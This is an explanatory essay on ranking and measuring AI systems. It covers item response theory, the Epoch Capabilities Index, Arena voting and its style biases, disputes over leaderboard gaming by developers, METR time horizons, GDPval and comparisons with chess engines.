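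*Item response theory* ranks systems without direct matches, by treating each test question as an opponent. A system wins by answering correctly. The theory comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

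This is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 Elo points. A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%.

If every system answers every question, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their raw scores. It is useful when systems answer different questions, because 70% on hard questions can then count for more than 80% on easy ones. Unlike voting, the method requires an answer key or a test to determine which answers are right.

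### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its index value, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α shows how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

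| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 points better than WeirdML does, but it also saturates sooner. A model needs to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

Benchmarks can be placed on a common scale when some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The second benchmark must be about 10 points harder on the common scale. Model Y is tested only on the first and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above X. Model Z is tested only on the second and also scores 73%, which puts it 20 points above X. Z is therefore 10 points ahead of Y, although they have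 the same score on different benchmarks.

The real calculation needs many such links because it also has to estimate the slopes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the values that minimized the squared errors in the predicted scores. Epoch now uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's capability.

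The zero point and unit are arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave every expected score unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two models have no margin of error. In the original paper, which used a different scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. A 100-point lead on the Elo scale always means a 64% win rate, but the meaning of a 10-point lead on Epoch's index depends on the benchmark. In the example above, it corresponds to 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

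The index excludes Arena's ratings because, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, the method needs scores between 0 and 1, and Elo-style ratings have no maximum. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. If developers train their models to do well on particular tests, it will overrate those models. Its curve rises to 100%, but Ho and colleagues note that scores may level off lower on a benchmark with errors, which should happen on SWE-bench Verified. They also suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

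*Messier* (2026) offers some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on Epoch's choices. It fitted the Rasch model to AI agents' results on individual tasks from a different collection of benchmarks. The resulting ranking of 74 models was broadly similar to Epoch's.

Like the Bradley-Terry model, the index gives each system a single number, which Ho and colleagues accept is a simplification. The index predicted most scores fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Someone choosing a model to fix software would therefore learn more from a sound coding benchmark than from the index.

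## Does the answer that wins a comparison deserve to win?

Arena's ratings predict which answers voters will choose, but they measure quality only if voters tend to choose the better answer. That is doubtful when the voters could not have written either answer, and Huyen thinks comparison may be the only option left in those cases.

*Llama 2* (2023) provides the best-known support for her view, claiming that people can usefully compare answers that are better than any they could write, much as they can appreciate art without being artists. Meta's annotators wrote example answers for the model to copy and also chose between pairs of the model's answers. The quality of their writing varied a lot, and a model that copies people can't write better than the best of them. According to the paper, their choices were probably more consistent.

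Training on these choices improved the model, so they can't have been random. But the paper illustrates the improvement by showing that the worst answers gradually disappeared, and rejecting a bad answer is easier than choosing between two excellent ones. The paper doesn't measure how often annotators picked the better answer when both were beyond their own ability.

Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, had graduate students fact-check a sample of the voters' comparisons and judge them again. The students agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. This is good agreement, but the sample compared GPT-4 Turbo with clearly weaker models, and the students could still check the answers.

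Huyen herself makes an exception for questions of fact, since a user who doesn't know the answer has no good basis for choosing. If a chatbot asks users to choose between "yes" and "no" on whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours, their votes show what they believe. She adds that training a model on such votes could teach it the wrong behaviour.

### How many voters have to notice

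A ranking can be right even if most voters can't tell which answer is better. Suppose one system always gives the better answer, but voters recognise this in only 10% of comparisons and guess in the other 90%. The better system wins all of the 10% and half of the rest, or 55% of the votes, a lead of about 35 Elo points. About 400 votes are enough to distinguish 55% from an even split.

The size of the lead depends on the voters as well as the systems:

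| Comparisons in which voters recognise the better answer | Votes for the better system | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 95% | 512 |

A small lead can mean that two systems are nearly equal or that voters can't see the difference. The 26-point gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026 could mean either.

The calculation also assumes that voters guess when they can't tell which answer is better. Suppose instead they recognise the better answer in 10% of comparisons, pick the more attractive-looking one in 20% and guess in 70%. If the better system always writes more plainly, it wins 10% plus half of 70%, or 45%, and ends up 35 points behind. If voters go by appearance whenever they don't recognise the better answer, the better system wins only 10% of the votes and ends up 382 points behind, so the ranking mostly measures style.

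### What voters reward

Voters seem to notice presentation more readily than factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to evaluate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating qualities such as accuracy separately made the AI judges noticeably better, especially on facts, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations. Asking people to rate accuracy separately probably doesn't help if they haven't checked the facts.

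Surge AI, a company that sells human-made data to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that made up something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. If Surge AI was right every time and there were no ties, voters picked the better answer 48% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed. But the company has an interest in showing that free votes are bad, and its result is far from the 72% to 83% agreement that Chiang and colleagues found. Part of the gap may be because later models were closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

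People also like longer answers, though less than many AI judges do. Huyen cites a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues that found this for creative writing. AlpacaEval ranks models by an AI judge's preferences. When *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) removed the effect of length from those preferences, the ranking's correlation with Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had rewarded length more than Arena's voters did.

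Even a modest preference for style can matter when ratings are close. In Soumik's small test, two people preferred formatted answers 57% of the time. On Arena, that preference would correspond to a 49-point difference, nearly twice the gap between first and tenth place.

### Correcting for style

In August 2024, the researchers who ran Arena wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they added answer length and formatting to the rating formula, a method they call *style control*. This lowered GPT-4o-mini's ranking and raised Claude's.

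A simplified version with length alone looks like this:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + s × L) / 400))

P is the chance that A wins, and R_A and R_B are the ratings. L is 1 if A's answer is much longer, −1 if B's is, and 0 if they are about the same length. The calculation estimates the ratings together with s, the number of points that extra length is worth.

Suppose A's answer is much longer than B's in 800 of 1,000 comparisons and about the same length in the other 200. A wins 480 of the 800 and 100 of the 200. That is 580 wins in 1,000, which puts A 56 points ahead under the ordinary formula. The new formula sets s to 70 and rates the two systems equally, because A wins only half of the comparisons in which the answers are about the same length.

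As with AI judges, the correction can go too far. If A's longer answers won because they contained more useful information, A deserved those votes.

Style control also corrects only for the features someone thought to include. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, noticed that newer models on Arena sounded more emotional than older ones, so they added emojis and tone to the formula. Arena acknowledges that cheerful answers may also tend to be better. Scale AI's rival ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, since a voter may prefer the answer that arrives first. The effects of style also vary by task. In August 2025 Arena found that they differed for web-search answers, so it returned to the ordinary formula for that ranking while it studied them.

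### Llama 4

Developers can game comparative evaluation by training a model to write the way voters like. Huyen still considers this kind of evaluation relatively hard to game, because there is no answer key to train a model on.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417 on Arena. That rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one people could download. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena responded that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised this version to suit human preference.

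Arena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). Surge AI gives the example of a user who asked what time it was and got bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer. The version that Meta had released came 32nd when Arena added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

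Real voters liked Meta's answers, so Meta didn't need any false votes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can also rise on rankings such as Arena's by using lists, links, bold text and emojis. People can also try to manipulate the votes. Researchers have found that a fairly small number of dishonest votes could change the top models' rankings, and since September 2025 Arena has discarded votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

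### Testing many versions and publishing one

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena of favouring a few large companies, based on data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Their main objection was to private testing. A company could put several unnamed versions of a model on Arena, see how each one did, and release only the best. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Arena replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and the two sides disagreed on several points:

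| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from testing many versions | In simulations, about 100 points with ten versions according to one passage and about 50 with twenty according to another | About 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive |
| The same model entered twice | Ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between | The margins of error overlap |
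| Who can test privately | A few preferred companies | Any developer, if Arena has the capacity, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| Share of data going to open models | 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for others that anyone can download | 40.9% for open models |
| Training on Arena data | Raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9% | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't apply to Arena's voters |

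The dispute about open models is mostly about definitions, since the two shares Singh and colleagues report add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Both sides are partly right about the model that Singh and colleagues entered twice. Each rating has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. But a company that can pick the higher rating benefits from chance. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena's estimate of an 11-point gain is plausible for models with more votes, but the simulated gain of 100 points looks far too high for luck alone. Arena says the researchers chose the spread of scores in that simulation arbitrarily.

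A lucky rating falls as new people vote, but the gain from choosing between versions that really differ remains. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. At least part of that gap is probably real. Arena approves of developers using the site to find their best model, but "best" means most popular with Arena's voters. Willison was disappointed that an early reply from Arena skipped over this problem. He thought the rules encouraged companies to game the system, and that hiding the other scores deprived the public of useful information about how well the companies were doing.

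Frequent testing also gives a company more data about what voters ask and like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

The training experiment is weaker evidence because ArenaHard uses an AI judge. Its results closely track Arena's, but an AI judge can reward a style more strongly than people do. Still, the training helped little on other tasks, so the model probably learned what Arena voters prefer more than it improved in general.

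Arena has since changed some of its rules. In June 2025 it began publishing a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Since September 2025 it has marked ratings based on votes from private tests as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This label should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score.

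The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also covers cases like Llama 4. A company that wants a rating published shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. But companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and allow perhaps three versions at a time.

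### Preferences that run in a circle

Even honest and careful voters can produce results that no ranking represents correctly. Suppose three equally large groups of voters compare systems A, B and C:

| What the group cares about most | Its order of preference |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A, B, C |
| Brevity | B, C, A |
| Tone | C, A, B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, show that majority votes can produce cycles of any length and strength. They also prove that any statistical model of a standard type that can represent such cycles lacks concavity, a mathematical property that makes ratings easy to calculate.

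When systems beat each other in a circle, a system's rating depends on which others take part. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 votes to 40, and all three have equal ratings. If two more systems that perform exactly like B join, and every pair meets equally often, A moves 28 points ahead of the B-type systems and 56 points ahead of C, even though voters still prefer C to A by 60 to 40. A gains only because it now faces more opponents that it beats.

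*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) found cases that could form such circles in existing ratings of AI answers for honesty, helpfulness and two other qualities. One answer can beat a second on honesty, the second can beat a third on helpfulness, and the third can beat the first on honesty or another quality. The researchers selected these cases deliberately, so they don't show how often the preferences of Arena's voters form circles. AI judges' preferences can form circles too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model that seems to contradict itself may be switching between several consistent orders of preference.

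One remedy is to measure the circular part of the results separately. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits the results into a part that fits a ranking and a part that doesn't. Someone choosing between two systems can also look at their head-to-head results.

### How two votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how much a ranking depends on individual votes. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and calculates the ratings again. These are the smallest numbers of votes it found that changed first place:

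| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena's web development ranking | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena's search ranking | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human graders | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

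On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 above another. In those votes, the version that rose had lost to systems ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence in the Bradley-Terry model, the formula used to calculate the rankings. If a system has a 90% chance of winning and loses, it falls 0.9 wins short of its expected total, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

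This is a worst case, because the method looks for the votes that matter most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied, which their confidence intervals also show. But Huang and colleagues found other rankings in which the intervals showed a single leader, and removing a small share of the votes still ended its lead.

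Deleting such votes just because they are surprising would also be a mistake. A weak model sometimes gives the better answer, and leaving out those cases would favour the models already at the top.

### Expert voters and harder questions

MT-Bench's ranking was much more robust than Arena's, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert graders and 80 carefully written questions. Those probably help, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, some of them very far apart in score, and a large gap takes more votes to close. With the same models, human graders produced a more robust ranking than an AI judge did, though this doesn't show that experts would do better than ordinary voters.

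In November 2025 Arena introduced a ranking called Arena Expert, based on the 5.5% of requests that need the most specific knowledge and reasoning. It also has rankings for fields such as medicine and law. Arena reports wider gaps between models on the expert requests. That would happen if specialists were better at recognising good answers, because a higher share of correct choices means a larger lead. But Arena selects the requests rather than the voters, and a difficult medical question may come from a doctor or from a worried patient, so the wider gaps don't prove that the voters chose correctly.

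Huang and colleagues suggest sending specialised requests to people who know the subject, and asking voters how confident they are. In the example where voters recognise the better answer 10% of the time, the ranking would need far fewer votes if they admitted to guessing the other 90% of the time. But asking about confidence only works if voters know when they are guessing, and someone who has read a fluent, well-formatted wrong answer may feel sure it is right.

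Since June 2026, Arena's ranking of AI agents, which carry out longer tasks, has also taken into account what users do, such as whether they download the files an agent made or tell it to try again. These measures can be flawed too. Until September 2026, one of them checked only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user had pointed it out, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and an agent that made no mistakes couldn't earn any.

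## Should AI systems be measured against each other or against people?

Even if voters and judges always picked the better answer, a ranking would show only which system is ahead. A human baseline seems more useful because people know roughly what a competent accountant or programmer can do. But it is expensive to measure, depends on which people the evaluators tested, and becomes less and less informative once every system has passed it.

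### When every system beats the baseline

When two AI systems both beat a professional almost every time, comparing them directly takes fewer comparisons to show which is better, and it avoids paying for the professional's work. Suppose graders prefer one system's work to the professional's 95% of the time and the other's 97% of the time. An evaluator would need about 740 comparisons with the professional for each system, or nearly 1,500 in all, to be confident that the second system is better. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the second system should win 63% of its direct comparisons with the first, and just over 50 of those would be enough.

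METR's time horizon depends on human baselines for its whole scale. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, has people do the tasks to see how long they take, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If the people had taken twice as long on every task, the best value of h would double as well, although the model's results would be the same.

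The choice of people therefore matters a lot. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on who is timed. A programmer who knows a project might fix a bug in one hour, while an equally skilled newcomer needs four. If that ratio held for every task, the same model's horizon would be four times as long when measured with the newcomers' times.

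Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Having three people do each of the other 26 would take at least 624 hours of skilled work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes time-horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks. Two of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 hours and over 270 hours, were far above that limit.

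Evaluators can rank AI systems without knowing how long the tasks take people. If one model completes more of the long tasks than another, it is ahead whether those tasks would take a person 20 hours or 60.

### GDPval with and without professionals

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark first measured AI systems against a human baseline and later against each other. The benchmark, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations who averaged 14 years' experience. A system has to produce what a client or manager would receive, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. In one task, it must produce a stage plan for a touring band that shows every microphone and loudspeaker.

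In the original version of GDPval, according to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the AI system and one by a professional. This is a pairwise comparison, but always against a person's work. *GDPval-AA v2*, from systems-analysis.ru, reports that the best model in OpenAI's own study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on about 47–48% of tasks. That figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a system that won 40% of comparisons, tied 10% and lost 50% would score 50% despite losing more often than it won.

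The evaluation company Artificial Analysis uses the 220 public tasks for its own version, GDPval-AA, in which AI models judge AI systems' work against that of other AI systems. At first, the only judge was Gemini 3 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company now draws one of three AI judges for each comparison and doesn't tell it which systems produced the work.

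This makes adding a new system far cheaper, because nobody has to pay an expert for every comparison. But the ratings now reflect what AI judges prefer. systems-analysis.ru reports that OpenAI's own automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. Those rates are fairly close, but Artificial Analysis uses different graders.

### How chess programs left people behind

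In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997. In 2006 his successor Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, which ran on an ordinary computer. Matches between champions and programs soon stopped being informative, and testers now rate the programs by having them play each other. The best programs are rated above 3,600 on public lists, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882.

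A top program's rating can't be compared directly with Carlsen's peak rating, because the two come from separate groups of players and games between programs can't show where the programs stand relative to people. If the ratings were comparable, a program with a lead of about 720 points would be expected to score 98% against Carlsen at his best. The Swedish Chess Computer Association set the level of its rating list using tournament games that programs played against Swedish players around 1990. In 2000 it lowered every rating by 100 points to bring the list closer to human ratings, though the programs hadn't got weaker and their order stayed the same.

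People can still learn something from games against programs if the program has a handicap. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a match against the program Komodo, which started each game without one of its knights.

Chess is unusually well suited to ranking. A program can't gain points by playing moves that only look good, and most people who compare programs want the strongest one and don't need it to meet a minimum standard.

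### Comparing solutions that are all correct

When every system gets the right answer, their solutions may still differ in ways that show which system is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether an AI judge can use those differences to predict how systems will do on harder questions.

To recreate past saturation, the researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as a reference for the next. They counted a question as saturated if the three strongest reference models all got it right. They sampled up to 100 saturated questions in each of four fields (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity) and kept the harder questions to check the predictions.

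The researchers showed the judge only correct solutions to the saturated questions. For each pair of solutions to the same question, presented in both orders, the judge predicted which came from the more capable model.

These choices alone would give a ranking without a scale. But the researchers had already measured the reference models' abilities on the harder questions, using item response theory. They could therefore work out how large a difference in ability usually lay behind a given preference, place the new models on the same scale, and compare the predictions with the new models' real results. For the 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared errors were:

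| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The reference models' average ability, for every new model | 1.37 |
| The judge's score for each solution separately | 1.01 |
| A numerical representation of each solution's text | 1.01 |
| Simple features such as length | 0.86 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.26 |

A squared error of 0.26 means predictions typically missed by about half a unit of ability, compared with a full unit for separate scores. The eight coding models from early 2026 spanned about one unit from weakest to strongest. Pairwise judging did best in coding, but still typically missed by 0.37 units there. It can probably tell a much better model from a much worse one, but not rank models of similar ability.

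The first row of the table is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. For coding models in early 2026, assuming that the average would rise as much as it had in the previous half-year would have given an error of about 0.14, by the study's ability estimates for all questions. Pairwise judging had the same error in coding over both periods. In late 2025, though, the coding models differed too much for any single guess to have an error below about 0.6, so the judge must have detected real differences between them.

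The method relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Removing that reasoning raised the error in predicting coding ability from 0.18 to 0.62. Companies often hide the reasoning of their best models, but the method still gave useful predictions for six proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For all six, its predictions of coding ability were more accurate than the reference average. The errors didn't grow for models further ahead of the strongest reference model.

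The method was less reliable in mathematics and science, where it did no better than the reference average in four of the ten half-year periods tested. The worst failure came in early 2025, when the tests first included reasoning models. A judge calibrated on models from late 2024 rated five of these reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low in mathematics. Their squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period, and hiding the reasoning reduced it only to 3.37. The low ratings gave evaluators false reassurance during a sudden jump in ability, when they most need a warning.

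The researchers could detect this failure only because they had harder questions with known answers. The method also needs such questions to measure the reference models used for calibration. If nobody could write harder questions, evaluators would have to use the predicted abilities of one generation to calibrate predictions for the next, and the errors could build up. Reading correct solutions can therefore keep an old benchmark useful for longer, but evaluators still need a new one.

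### What a ranking leaves out

Some system always comes first in a ranking, even if none is good enough. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It scored 33.2%, which means about two thirds of its answers missed at least one grading criterion. A company that saw only the ranking might have the top system read its contracts without knowing how low its score was.

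The score needs interpretation because each task has almost 13 criteria on average. A system that met each one 92% of the time, with unrelated errors, would meet all of them in only about a third of its answers. The score at least lets a buyer ask whether that is acceptable, which may depend on whether the system missed a footnote or the main figure.

Some failures should count against a system no matter what else it does well. AutomationBench-AA tests systems on office software such as e-mail and customer databases. Artificial Analysis scores a task on this benchmark as zero if the system breaks one of the task's guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. A grader who only chooses the better of two results could prefer one that broke a guardrail, because the other might be worse overall or have broken one too.

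Dangerous capabilities need to be measured against a fixed level for the same reason. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, defines "High" and "Critical" levels by the harm a system could make possible, regardless of how capable rival systems are. A ranking can't show whether any system has crossed a threshold, because all of them could cross it at the same time without changing places.

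Saturation is less of a problem for decisions like these. A driving test is still useful when most people pass it, because its purpose is to keep people who can't drive off the road. If every new model passes a test of whether it can break into a certain kind of network, the test no longer ranks the models, but it still shows that they can all do it. Evaluators need a harder test only if they also care about a higher threshold.

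Someone deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised also needs to know how often it fails, and a 50% time horizon is a poor guide to that. With β = 1 in the formula above, a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about six minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, and they would have to be so short that reliable human times would be hard to get. A measured level can also be misleading if the test is unlike the job. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that AI agents do much worse when graders consider the overall quality of the result than when a program scores it.

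Replacing workers raises the question of cost as well. Suppose a professional needs eight hours to write a report, at $50 an hour. An AI system writes a draft for $1, and she needs an hour to check it. If she accepts a share p of the drafts and writes the other reports herself, the average cost is

1 + 50 + 400 × (1 − p)

With p = 48%, that is $259, compared with $400 without the system. The system saves money whenever p is above about 13%, so it can be worth using even if its work is usually worse than hers. But this assumes she catches every bad draft. If she misses some, the cost of those errors could easily exceed the savings. A manager needs all these numbers, and a system's rank doesn't provide them.

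People aren't always the right standard, either. A human baseline is also a comparison, although a more familiar one. It suits a decision about whether to replace a worker, but sometimes the standard should come from what the task requires. A control system for a chemical plant has to keep the pressure below a safe limit even if human operators sometimes fail to, and a rough translation of a menu can be useful even if a professional translator would do better.

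### Entering human work as a competitor

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by treating people's work as one more competitor in the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this in June 2026 by setting human performance on GDPval-AA at 1,000. On that scale, Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,638 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,531. Under the usual Elo formula, the three models' work would beat the professionals' work about 99%, 98% and 96% of the time, respectively.

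The human entry lets readers compare the models with professionals. On an older version of the scale, TechCentral reported 1,890 for Opus 4.8 and 1,769 for GPT-5.5. The 121-point gap is close to the 107-point gap on the new scale, but nobody could tell from the old ratings whether either model was better than a professional.

The 99% is far above the 47–48% that OpenAI's experts gave the best model nine months earlier. Much of the difference is probably real progress, but the graders also changed from experts to AI models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 appear on both scales, which allows a rough check. Their ratings imply that human work would score about 1,240 to 1,250 on the old scale. systems-analysis.ru lists GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, at 1,294 on that scale, so it should beat professionals about 57% of the time. But GPT-5 came second to Opus 4.1 in OpenAI's study, so the experts presumably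 thought it matched or beat professionals less than half the time. This may be because Artificial Analysis gave the models different tools, but its AI judges may also be more generous to AI work than experts are.

The human entry also becomes less useful as the systems improve. If people's work wins only 2 of 200 comparisons with a system, the system's lead could be from about 570 to 1,170 points. An evaluator can instead compare people with older, weaker systems, then compare those systems with the newest ones. The human rating then depends on the Bradley-Terry formula being accurate across a long chain of comparisons, as does the comparison between Carlsen and today's chess programs.

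Stronger human competitors would delay the problem. An evaluator could compare the AI system with the best of several professionals' attempts, a team with more time, or a professional who uses AI. Each option would cost more than a single professional's work, and the last would no longer show how AI compares with people working without it.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the fixed point for its ratings to make them more stable as new models arrived. The current version sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. This implies that it would beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time, but the ratings no longer show how either model compares with professionals.

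### Do comparisons never saturate?

Huyen is right that comparative ratings have no maximum, so no system can reach the equivalent of 100%. She argues that comparative evaluation can never saturate as long as newer, stronger models keep arriving, but a ranking can still fail to separate the best systems.

GDPval-AA may be close to that point. In late November the first six entries scored between 1,830 and 1,866, with margins of error of 22 to 27 points, so all six intervals overlapped. Two of the six were the same model, Opus 5.5, at different effort settings. Artificial Analysis could separate some of the others by collecting more comparisons, but the first and third entries were only ten points apart. Showing a difference that small would take about 4,600 direct comparisons, or 21 rounds of all 220 tasks.

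Claude Fable 5.2, the newest of the six, came out in November but was 36 points behind Opus 5.5, which came out in September. It may be no better at this work, or it may be better in ways that the tasks don't test or the judges don't detect. Huyen's condition doesn't help here, because applying it requires knowing from other evidence whether the newer model is stronger.

A ranking can also stop measuring ability even when it has no ties. If two systems answer every question correctly, voters who have to choose between them may go by style, and the ratings will still differ.

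Converting ratings to scores can reintroduce a maximum. For AA-Briefcase, a test of longer business projects, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a system's rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1 before including it in its overall index. Any system rated 2,500 or higher would score 1. The company says it may change the numbers in this formula as models improve.

Comparisons between chess programs saturate because of the task itself, even though the rules settle every game and opponents keep improving. The best programs draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, probably because neither side can force a win if both play well enough. To make the test hard enough to show which program is better, organisers of computer tournaments start games from positions that favour one side and have each program play both sides.
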